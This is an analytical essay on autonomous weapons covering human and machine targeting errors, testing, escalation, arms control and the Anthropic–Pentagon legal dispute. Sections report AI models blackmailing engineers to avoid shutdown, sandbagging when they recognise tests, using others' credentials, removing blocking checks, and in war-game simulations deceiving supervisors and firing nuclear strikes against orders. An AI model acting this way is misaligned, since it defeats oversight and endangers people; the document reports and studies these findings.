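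Hawley does not want to abolish automatic mode, because a large salvo of missiles could overwhelm a crew that had to approve every shot. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, partly because it expected future Patriots to face missiles and hostile aircraft at the same time.

### When people make the mistake

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a network of radars and computers, but people interpreted its data and decided to fire. As the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported, the airliner was climbing at low speed along a civilian route. The crew misread the data and thought the plane was descending at the speed of a fighter, perhaps to attack. Captain Will Rogers then ordered two missiles launched.

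Navy investigators attributed the mistake largely to stress from a gun battle with Iranian speedboats a few minutes earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reports that the crew had trained with Aegis for a year, including in simulated combat, but had never faced the pressure of a real battle. So people can also fail in conditions unlike those they trained in.

The ship's computer now appears to have contributed to the error, although Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that leaked findings blamed the operators. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-020-1*, the computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about the old number, his crew told him that the aircraft was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the navy jet. On a nearby ship, the USS Sides, Captain David Carlson correctly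 judged that the aircraft approaching the Vincennes was an airliner. He did not report this because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its Aegis radar, had a better picture.

An automatic weapon using the correct altitude and speed might have held its fire, but only if its programmers had specified how to treat a climbing aircraft in a civilian corridor. Computers are not subject to stress, but they can still misidentify aircraft, as the Patriot's did in 2003 when they classified a Tornado jet as a missile.

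Ramos made his own mistake in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

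Ramos now argues that AI should inform such decisions but never make them. Software that combined the sensor feeds might have spotted a contradiction that he missed. But the 2009 firefight is poor evidence for leaving the decision to a person, since an experienced leader with excellent soldiers and several sources of information got it wrong. Ramos's case rests mostly on his further claim that AI can calculate but cannot judge, and that more data and computing power will not change this, which a single firefight cannot show.

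The story better supports keeping somebody in contact with the weapon. Ramos learned of his mistake from a panicked radio call, which a drone cut off by jamming could not have received.

### Comparing machines with real people

A general chooses between real soldiers and real machines, so it makes more sense to compare the machines with the average soldier, as Arkin does, than with a perfect human. But supporters of autonomous weapons should not compare the Vincennes crew with software that has no record of mistakes only because no army has used it.

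We cannot tell from these incidents whether people or software make more mistakes. The Defense Science Board also recorded that an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery during the same invasion, mistaking it for an enemy missile system. That makes two mistaken attacks by Patriots on aircraft and one by a pilot on a Patriot. To turn these counts into error rates, researchers would need to know how many decisions people and software each made and how difficult those decisions were. They should also measure how people and software perform together, as Ramos proposes, because a person might catch the software's mistakes or might defer to it, as Carlson did.

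Mistakes can also cluster in ways that an average error rate doesn't show. Ramos's order affected the soldiers under his command, and a leader on the next ridge might have judged the same reports differently. Copies of the same software, however, tend to make the same mistake under the same conditions.

Imagine an army that flies 1,000 drones a day and averages two mistaken attacks. If the mistakes are independent of each other, ten or more will happen on only about one day in 20,000. But suppose that all the mistakes come from one shared fault, which appears on one day in 500 and affects every drone. The average is still two a day (1,000 ÷ 500), but they all come on the same day, when 1,000 drones attack the wrong things. An enemy who discovers the fault may be able to choose the day. (Opposing systems that set each other off are a separate danger.)

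People can share faults too. The army taught Patriot crews in different batteries the same misplaced trust in automatic mode. Hawley had warned about this in a 1992 paper, and in 2017 he found that the army still had not fully corrected its training. Engineers who find a fault in software, however, can correct every copy within days. This helps much more if they find the fault in a test than if they find it after the thousand drones have attacked.

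### What research on general AI models implies

Several findings from 2026 concern general AI models, such as Claude and GPT, which can follow instructions on many kinds of tasks. Developers use alignment training to make these models behave as intended. In December, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote that this training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*).

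Other research supports this. In an earlier Anthropic study, AI models in fictional scenarios blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* reports that training a model on similar scenarios reduced blackmail in the test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that whether a model was trained on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI made little difference in more realistic tests.

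Chloe Li and her colleagues got better results by first training models on documents explaining the reasons for their intended values, and only then on examples of good behaviour. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the rate of harmful behaviour in shutdown scenarios fell from 54 to 7 per cent in one model and from 68 to 5 per cent in another. Developers can therefore reduce poor generalisation, which is a common problem. But the team studied only one kind of misbehaviour, and a 5 per cent failure rate would be very high for a weapon.

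Tests of general models have also become harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, suspects that the model did worse on some biology tests, deliberately or not, because it recognised them as tests.

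OpenAI found that models which often reason about how they will be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models, but they were less reliable for predicting how often a model would misbehave.

These findings do not transfer directly to the small image recognisers on Ukrainian and Russian drones. A program that only scores how closely an image resembles a tank cannot detect a test and behave differently during it. It also has no character for alignment training to shape. It may still perform worse at the front than on a test range, but only because the images are different. The closest parallel is between a general model that improves only on cases like its test and a weapon that its developers have tuned to one test site. Even there, the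 worry about recognisers is based on their own record of brittleness, and the research on Claude adds little to it.

The findings matter much more if an army puts a general model in charge of weapons. Such a model might interpret a commander's written orders, decide which vehicles matter most and direct a swarm against them. It could handle some situations that a simple recogniser can't, and might understand, for example, that a crew waving a white sheet is surrendering. But a tester who saw it spare the crew would have less reason to be confident that it would do the same in battle. Amodei's objection is to this kind of system, since he argues that frontier AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

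Checking such a model's reasoning may not solve the problem. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An officer who read the model's written reasoning before a mission might therefore miss the real reasons it chose its targets.

### What testing would have to show

A useful test has to measure how often the weapon would attack ordinary objects in the place where the army wants to use it. Ruling out rare errors takes many trials. If a weapon makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. In the open-sea example, the limit was wrongly flagging 1 per cent of other vessels, so about 300 trials without a mistake would be enough (3 ÷ 0.01). In the city example, the limit was one ordinary object in 20,000, so testers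 would need about 60,000 trials without a mistake.

Testers could run 60,000 trials on recorded video, but they could hardly make that many live flights. A hundred flights without a mistaken attack would show only that the rate of such attacks is probably below 3 per cent per flight. Testers would have to rely on recordings and simulations, and use a smaller number of flights to check that these predict what the weapon does. The trials also have to be varied, because testing on 60,000 pictures of the same car park is little help in predicting how the weapon will perform in the next street. Some trials should come from places and seasons that the developers have never used, with separate results for each, since the average could be good even if the weapon failed completely in snow.

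To test for deception, the army needs a team that is free to invent its own tricks. Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt. The team should probably have a copy of the software, because a real enemy may capture one. OpenAI similarly uses AI agents to search for situations in which its models misbehave. The agents have found models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked their work. Such a search can find failures that a fixed list of tests would miss, but it does not show how often they would happen in normal use.

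Testers are most likely to find badly stated goals when they depart from the script, for example by adding an abandoned tank, a crew trying to surrender or an order with two possible meanings. Hawley reported that mistakes like those of 2003 still happened in tests of Patriot software upgrades, especially when events went off-script and operators faced situations they had not trained for. He also criticised the Pentagon for leaving most serious testing until a weapon's design is nearly finished, when it is usually too late to change much.

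To compare the machine fairly with people, testers should give human crews the same scenes, information and time. They would also have to repeat much of the testing after a significant software update. Ukraine's two-week update cycle leaves time to rerun recorded scenes, but probably not to repeat a large programme of flights. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that current certification procedures were designed for conventional weapons and give little guidance on measuring AI.

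Even a good test leaves some uncertainty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. AI companies can keep monitoring their models after release, but an explosive drone that loses its link usually destroys its own records when it attacks, so an army gets the least information about the attacks in which autonomy matters most. The army could send a second drone to film the results, or have some drones search for targets and return without attacking, so that analysts could check which targets the software would have chosen.

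## Effects on alliances, escalation and arms races

A mistaken attack by an autonomous weapon can harm the state that used it beyond the battlefield. Allies may refuse the use of their bases, an enemy may interpret a malfunction as the start of an offensive, and rivals may build similar weapons for fear of falling behind. Giving up human control could therefore help an army win more engagements but leave its country weaker abroad.

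### Could we strike, and should we?

In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) argues that if AI speeds up targeting so much that people stop exercising judgement, NATO could lose more in legitimacy than it gains in destroyed targets. He thinks much of the alliance's strength has come from a shared belief that its members use force within limits set by law and democratic accountability.

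In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. Established rules guide the legal adviser, but the policy adviser has no such rules because the answer depends on the political consequences of one strike at one moment. A lawful strike may anger a country whose support is necessary for a peace settlement, divide a coalition, or end the cooperation of local people who have been supplying intelligence.

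Summers gives the example of a commander responsible for scores of coalition deaths, located by intelligence in a compound in a crowded area. A strike would be lawful. Even if the commander's group were due to begin peace talks the next morning, software that ranks targets by military value would probably put him near the top, because satellite images of the compound would not show that talks were planned.

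The article is about decision support systems, not autonomous weapons. A policy adviser can still ask "should we?" about each target a decision support system suggests, if there is time, but with an autonomous weapon somebody has to answer that question before launch for every attack the weapon might make. That is fairly easy when the targets are missiles flying at a ship or tanks crossing a border, because the political consequences hardly vary from one target to the next. It is much harder when the targets are individual commanders in a city. The article's argument is therefore strongest against uses that the Red Cross and others who want limits would already forbid.

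History partly supports the premise that legitimacy has military value. In March 2003, Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory, and the United States had to abandon a planned large northern front. But the alliance survived, and Turks objected to the war itself, not to how the Americans chose their targets. Summers's argument requires that allies also care about how targets are chosen.

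### The school in Minab

The war with Iran provided a test of the consequences of a targeting disaster. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 dead, including 123 children aged 13 or under.

The Pentagon's investigation was still unpublished in late October, so most of what is known about AI's part comes from officials who described the findings to Bloomberg. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* recounts Bloomberg's report in detail. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite pictures taken over almost a decade showed new walls, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst noticed some of these changes in 2019 but recorded them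 in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

The Maven targeting software then included the site among those it recommended for attack on the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the target, but they had only days to assess more than 1,000 targets, and confidence in the old label stayed high. Central Command, which ran the campaign, had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site.

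Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reported that, according to officials who spoke to Bloomberg, some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Palantir has since built tools to re-check the intelligence behind a target. CNN's sources put more of the blame on people. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, which staff ignored for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

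At Minab, AI probably mattered most by helping planners assemble a thousand targets so quickly that they had little time to check each one. The evidence above does not show that AI decided to attack the school by itself, and the same outdated record could have led to the children's deaths without any AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade partly because targeting databases did not show the embassy's new location. Three people died, and China suspended several sets of talks with Washington.

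The case is also poor evidence about whether human approval prevents mistakes, because the several people who reviewed the target all worked from the same wrong label. An autonomous weapon that could recognise a playground and abandon its attack might have done better than a Tomahawk flying to fixed coordinates, but one that relied on the database would have done no better.

The strike damaged America's standing. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission believed American forces had intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site but did not verify it adequately. The mission called this recklessness, which is worse than negligence. It also concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building,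 not the nearby base, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House accused the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades".

Secrecy may have made the damage worse. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to hold back the findings until after the November midterm elections. An official quoted by KEYT instead attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. None of these accounts describes an ally closing a base or withholding intelligence because of Minab. The strike is therefore good evidence that rushed targeting can end in disaster, but much weaker evidence that the disaster led allies to stop helping the United States.

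### Whether people punish autonomy or mistakes

If foreigners objected to the autonomy itself, an autonomous weapon would do political damage that other weapons would not. In an Ipsos survey published in 2021, 61 per cent of adults across 28 countries opposed lethal autonomous weapons. But a survey like this does not show that anyone would change their vote over the issue, or that any country would leave an alliance.

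Experiments suggest that public opposition to autonomous weapons depends heavily on circumstances. *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (Horowitz, 2016) found that Americans became more supportive of developing these weapons if they believed other countries were doing so, and much more willing to use them to protect American troops. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, 2024) found that Americans' attitudes depended strongly on whether they thought the weapons made more mistakes than human-operated ones, but found only limited evidence that concern about human dignity mattered.

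These results suggest that people would punish a disaster like Minab much more than autonomy itself. However, the participants in both experiments were Americans answering questions about American weapons. A German voter gains little when a machine takes an American soldier's place, so might be less forgiving. An Estonian who fears a Russian invasion might be more forgiving, and perhaps worry most about whether the weapons worked. Little research seems to have tested whether voters in allied countries would withdraw their support.

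Allies may also have practical objections. According to the Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, training the software of a fully autonomous weapon in effect codifies the Pentagon's interpretation of the laws of war. Most of America's NATO allies have ratified the 1977 protocol that sets out many of those laws in detail, but the United States has not. In a coalition today, an allied lawyer can object to a particular strike, but if the rules are already in the software, the ally has to object before the weapon is launched or even built. Summers therefore wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements should be left to humans.

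Erik Lin-Greenberg argued in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that AI could speed up military operations, leaving coalition partners less time to consult each other and agree on what to do. He also argued that differences in their data and technology could make it harder for them to fight together.

### How two automatic systems can set each other off

The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer explained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) how autonomous weapons could start a battle that neither side's government wanted. Suppose two opposing swarms patrol close to each other during a crisis. Each could destroy much of the other within seconds, so a swarm that waits for a human decision may not survive. Both armies therefore program their swarms to return fire at once. Then one swarm's sensors mistake a glint of sunlight for a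 rocket's flame, and the swarm fires. The other swarm correctly detects an attack and fires back. The fighting may be well under way before an officer on either side understands what happened.

The programs that control two armies' autonomous weapons may each be safe on their own test ranges but behave dangerously together. Neither army can find this problem in testing, because each keeps its software secret from the other.

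In 1983, sunlight reflecting off clouds triggered a Soviet satellite warning of American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real attack would begin with only five missiles and reported the warning as a false alarm. He had minutes to think, which he would not have had in a fight between swarms of autonomous weapons.

The danger depends on how strongly each side's software responds. Suppose one swarm fires a single missile by mistake, and each side then answers every missile it detects with an average of *r* missiles. The average size of the *n*th response is:

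missiles = r^n

If *r* is 1.5, the tenth response contains about 58 missiles (1.5^10) and, at five seconds per response, comes in less than a minute. If *r* is 0.8, the exchange will probably die out, because the average response falls to about 0.1 missiles by the tenth. Engineers could therefore reduce the risk by making each response smaller than the attack, or by limiting how many shots a swarm may fire before a person has to approve more.

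Stock markets use pauses as a similar safeguard. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push the Dow Jones index to about 9 per cent below the previous day's close, and a five-second pause in an important futures market helped prices recover. But no authority can pause two enemy swarms the way an exchange can halt trading for everybody at once, and the side that pauses first may lose its weapons.

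There is also evidence that uncrewed weapons can limit escalation. Warships with automatic guns have operated near each other for decades without starting a battle, although these guns fire only at objects that threaten the ship. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Autonomous weapons might therefore make skirmishes more common but easier to stop. Fighting near nuclear launchers or missile submarines could still escalate, because a government that expects to lose such weapons may feel pressure to use them first.

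### Language models in simulated crises

IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that AI software that advises commanders could also cause unintended escalation, even when a person formally remains in control. Researchers have put general AI models in charge of imaginary countries to see how they would handle a crisis.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises two of these studies. In one, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as the leaders of eight countries. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. All five models tended to escalate at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose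 extreme violence or a nuclear attack.

Rongwu Xu and colleagues (2025) ran 14,400 simulations with 12 newer models. Some models deceived their supervisors without being told to, and some launched nuclear strikes against direct orders. Models with better reasoning were not reliably safer.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London set up a more detailed contest in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

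At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands, even when it was losing badly. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a known, fixed end time.

It is hard to say how much worse this is than what people would do. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario affected the models significantly. Payne's games had no comparable human players. Nobody dies in a game, so a model that treats it as a contest to win may not show how it would advise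 a real president. Newer models have also replaced all three models he tested.

The simulations are therefore a reason not to let a language model decide when to escalate, and to be careful about taking its advice under a deadline. They provide little evidence about a drone whose software only recognises tanks.

### Whether safer wars are easier to start

Fear of casualties helps restrain democratic governments from going to war. Critics argue that leaders will fight more often if machines can do the fighting. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, Nathan Wood (2022) gives several replies, some from the philosopher Maciej Zając.

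Wood argues that casualties are not the main restraint on going to war. The United States could bomb Barbados or Grenada into surrender today with almost no losses, but the political, economic and moral consequences stop it from doing so. He says governments that ignore those consequences usually ignore their own casualties too, as Russia has done in Ukraine. Wood and Riesen both point out that if reducing casualties is an objection to autonomous weapons, it is equally an objection to body armour and field hospitals.

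Russia has accepted enormous losses in Ukraine, but after its unpopular mobilisation of September 2022 it relied heavily on prisoners and highly paid volunteers. This suggests that casualties still limit whom the government dares to send to fight, and a supply of autonomous weapons would loosen that limit.

Wood also thinks some wars ought to be easier to start. In 1994, the Rwandan genocide killed at least 500,000 people in about 100 days. The killers mostly used simple weapons, and a modest outside force might have saved hundreds of thousands. But 19 American servicemen had died in Somalia the year before, and there was little support for another mission. Wood believes autonomous weapons would remove this obstacle, and that almost all the additional wars would be humanitarian.

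He gives little reason to expect that last result, since a weapon that makes it politically easier to stop a genocide also makes it easier to overthrow a government for worse reasons. Autonomous weapons may also weaken a democracy's safeguards. In 2011, the Obama administration argued that its bombing of Libya did not count as "hostilities" under the law that limits wars without congressional approval to 60 days, partly because American forces faced little risk of casualties. If a war fought mainly by machines falls outside such laws, a president can fight it for longer without legislative approval. Saving lives without sending soldiers is also difficult in practice. An autonomous drone can destroy a militia's trucks, but protecting people in a church from neighbours with machetes probably requires troops on the ground.

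Wood argues that autonomous weapons give governments options short of war. When Russia invaded Ukraine, NATO governments sent weapons rather than troops because they feared that sending troops would lead to a much larger war. In Wood's view, advanced autonomous weapons could do nearly as much as foreign troops without the same risk of escalation, and they suit a country short of soldiers because they need few operators. Allies that already had such weapons might also deter an invasion.

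Events since 2022 mostly support him on escalation. Western governments sent tanks, fighter aircraft and long-range missiles, and Russia did not attack NATO in response. But the risk was not negligible. In November 2024, after Washington let Ukraine fire American missiles deep into Russia, Moscow loosened its stated conditions for using nuclear weapons and fired a new type of ballistic missile at the city of Dnipro. A supplier would also have to decide who sets an autonomous weapon's targets. If the supplier's engineers kept rewriting the software during the war, Russia could reasonably ask whether they had joined the fighting. Much of this help does not require weapons that choose their own targets, as drones with terminal guidance have shown.

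### When rivals have reason to hold back

Whether rivals would show restraint over autonomous weapons depends partly on what a state gains by being the only one to build them. Supporters of the weapons often assume that rivals will not hold back. In this table, the first number in each cell shows how good the outcome is for one state, and the second how good it is for its rival. The value of being the only side with the weapons is *x*.

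| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3, 3 | 0, *x* |
| State builds | *x*, 0 | 1, 1 |

If *x* is 4, the race is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each side does better by building, whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or builds (1 instead of 0). Both therefore build and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back.

If *x* is 2, neither side gains by building while the other holds back, so mutual restraint is stable. But a state that expects its rival to build should build too. If *p* is the chance that the rival is holding back, restraint is worth 3*p* on average and building is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better only when *p* is above one half. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint can therefore end up in a race if they distrust each other.

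The value of *x* depends on how long a lead lasts. If rivals can copy or counter a weapon within months, a country gains less by building it alone, so the arguments against a lasting advantage are also arguments that restraint is possible. A government that believes a short lead could win a war would give *x* a much higher value.

Verification can make restraint stable even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both states have agreed to hold back, and *d* is the chance that inspectors catch a cheat before the weapons are ready. If they do, the other state builds too and both get 1. On average, cheating is then worth:

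value of cheating = 4(1 − d) + 1d = 4 − 3d

This is less than 3, the value of keeping the agreement, when *d* is above one third. The inspectors need a reasonable chance of finding a violation, but they don't have to be perfect.

Limits on autonomous weapons are much harder to verify than limits on nuclear missiles. Sauer (2021) points out in *Stepping back from the brink* that inspectors cannot tell from the outside how much a weapon depends on human input, and that some of its software may run on computers far away. Cold War treaties relied on counting objects such as missiles and tanks, which does not work if the forbidden part is a program.

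Inspectors have solved similar problems when there was something physical to measure. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts developed a detector that could tell them apart by their neutron signals. Fujimoto and Benz write that AI has no equivalent, because researchers cannot yet examine a neural network and reach conclusions that all other experts would accept. Private companies develop much of the technology, and it may change faster than diplomats can negotiate.

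Inspectors could catch only the most obvious cheats. A drone with no antenna, like the one that hit Zaporizhzhia, cannot receive a person's approval in flight, but a drone with an antenna may not need approval either. Mark Gubrud and Altmann proposed in 2013 that weapons keep tamper-proof records showing that a person had authorised each attack. This might work for investigating an incident afterwards, if the records survived, but it would do little to stop a state from keeping a second version of the software for wartime.

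### Replicator and the race with China

This matters most for the rivalry between China and the United States. The Belfer Center study, whose timeline runs to December 2024, examined what the Replicator programme could contribute in a war over Taiwan. It concluded that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons in such a war because Chinese jamming could make communication impossible. In wargames, the United States could lose dozens of ships and run out of long-range munitions within a week. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, wanted China's leaders to consider the risks of aggression every day and conclude that "today is not the day".

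The study also warned of a *security dilemma*, in which one state's defensive preparations make another feel threatened, so it arms too and both become less safe. Replicator could lead China to build more autonomous weapons and defences against them. Better Chinese jamming would then make American drones that need a communications link less useful and increase the pressure for full autonomy. According to the study, this race could favour Beijing, which has more industrial capacity, a stronger commercial drone industry and lower costs, and which the study describes as consistently disregarding international law.

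If China expected to do well in a race, it might value mutual building at 2 in the table instead of 1. Cheating would then be worth 4 − 2*d*, and inspectors would need at least an even chance of catching it. If China valued mutual building at 3 or more, it would have no reason to agree to restraint. A Chinese manufacturing advantage therefore makes an agreement harder to reach, even though it makes the race less attractive to the United States.

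Autonomous weapons might not help in a blockade of Taiwan, which a Belfer Center study describes as China's most likely strategy. It predicts that American leaders would avoid fully autonomous attacks during a blockade and use autonomous systems to gather intelligence instead, or perhaps to lay advanced mines. Coast guard vessels, warships and merchant ships would share the same waters, and one mistaken attack could turn the blockade into a war. The case for fully autonomous weapons therefore rests mainly on deterring or defeating an invasion, when large numbers of warships and landing craft would be crossing the strait.

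The predictions about an arms race are plausible, but Replicator fell too far short of its target to test them well, and the study estimated that the fully autonomous weapons needed for Taiwan were at least five years away. China was expanding its forces and its drone industry long before Replicator began, so a larger Chinese arsenal would not show that Replicator caused the growth. American secrecy could make the dilemma worse. The Pentagon publishes its rules for autonomous weapons but has kept many details of Replicator vague, so Chinese planners have to guess how many weapons there are and what they can do.

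### What the United Nations talks can change

A treaty could help if it gave rivals better reasons to trust each other, but the talks in Geneva work by consensus, so any major military power can block an agreement. Russia was already arguing in 2019 that existing law was enough. In November 2025, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5 for a resolution urging progress towards rules on autonomous weapons. Russia and the United States voted against it.

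Sauer thinks diplomats lost years trying to define a class of weapons to ban, the approach they had used for landmines. He prefers a positive duty to keep human control over the use of force, whatever the weapon. The September 2026 working description partly follows this approach, because it concerns what a system can do without its operator. But if each state may choose its own form of control, as Russia wants, two rivals could both comply fully even if one required a person to approve every attack and the other required only a launch order.

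The rules that the experts are to write by late 2028 may not be binding. Even if a binding rule required human control, neither Washington nor Beijing would know what software the other's drones were running. The talks could still produce smaller measures that states can check, such as a minimum distance between armed swarms and the other side's warships. Radar can measure that distance, and the separation would give officers more time to find out whether a flash was a rocket or the sun.

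## Who decides which values a weapon serves

People inside each country will decide what its autonomous weapons may attack, whatever rules states agree on in Geneva. Governments usually say that such decisions reflect the nation's values, but that phrase can mean the government's orders, the law, the public's convictions or the conscience of the people who fight, and these sometimes conflict.

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Lieutenant William Calley said his captain had ordered the killings, but the captain denied it. The killings were illegal whoever ordered them, and in 1971 a court-martial convicted Calley of murdering at least 22 people. In a Gallup poll, 79 per cent of Americans disapproved of the verdict, many because they thought his superiors shared the blame. During the massacre, a helicopter pilot named Hugh Thompson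 followed his conscience and landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers. He told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked, and had the villagers flown out.

A drone that only compares objects with a list of targets would have attacked whatever the list described. The people who wrote its orders and software would have settled the conflict in advance, perhaps without noticing it. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court after a dispute over whether the company that supplies the software may limit its use.

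### From "any lawful use" to the blacklist

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, in March 2025. The terms allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon did not treat these terms as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

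That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract terms from December to March. Meanwhile, on 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

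At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's capabilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the restrictions. That law lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Two days later, Amodei publicly refused and called the threats contradictory, because one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

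On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The company sued in California over one designation and in Washington over the other.

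### Two courts, two laws

The law at issue in California covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit that definition and that the government had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism. She noted that the government's entire justification was in a four-page memo. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "I think we are very close here". Lin struck down the designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but she accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

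The appeals court in Washington was less sympathetic, and in April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reported that the court weighed a financial risk to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

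The law in the Washington case is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

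Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" follows words about sabotage and malice and so should cover only hostile or deceptive conduct. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor that enforces lawful restrictions in good faith must either accept the defense secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

The two courts ruled on different laws, so both could be right, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions. But the courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that the Pentagon was retaliating against Anthropic's speech, while the majority found that it was responding to the company's refusal of a contract term. Neither court decided whether software should choose targets.

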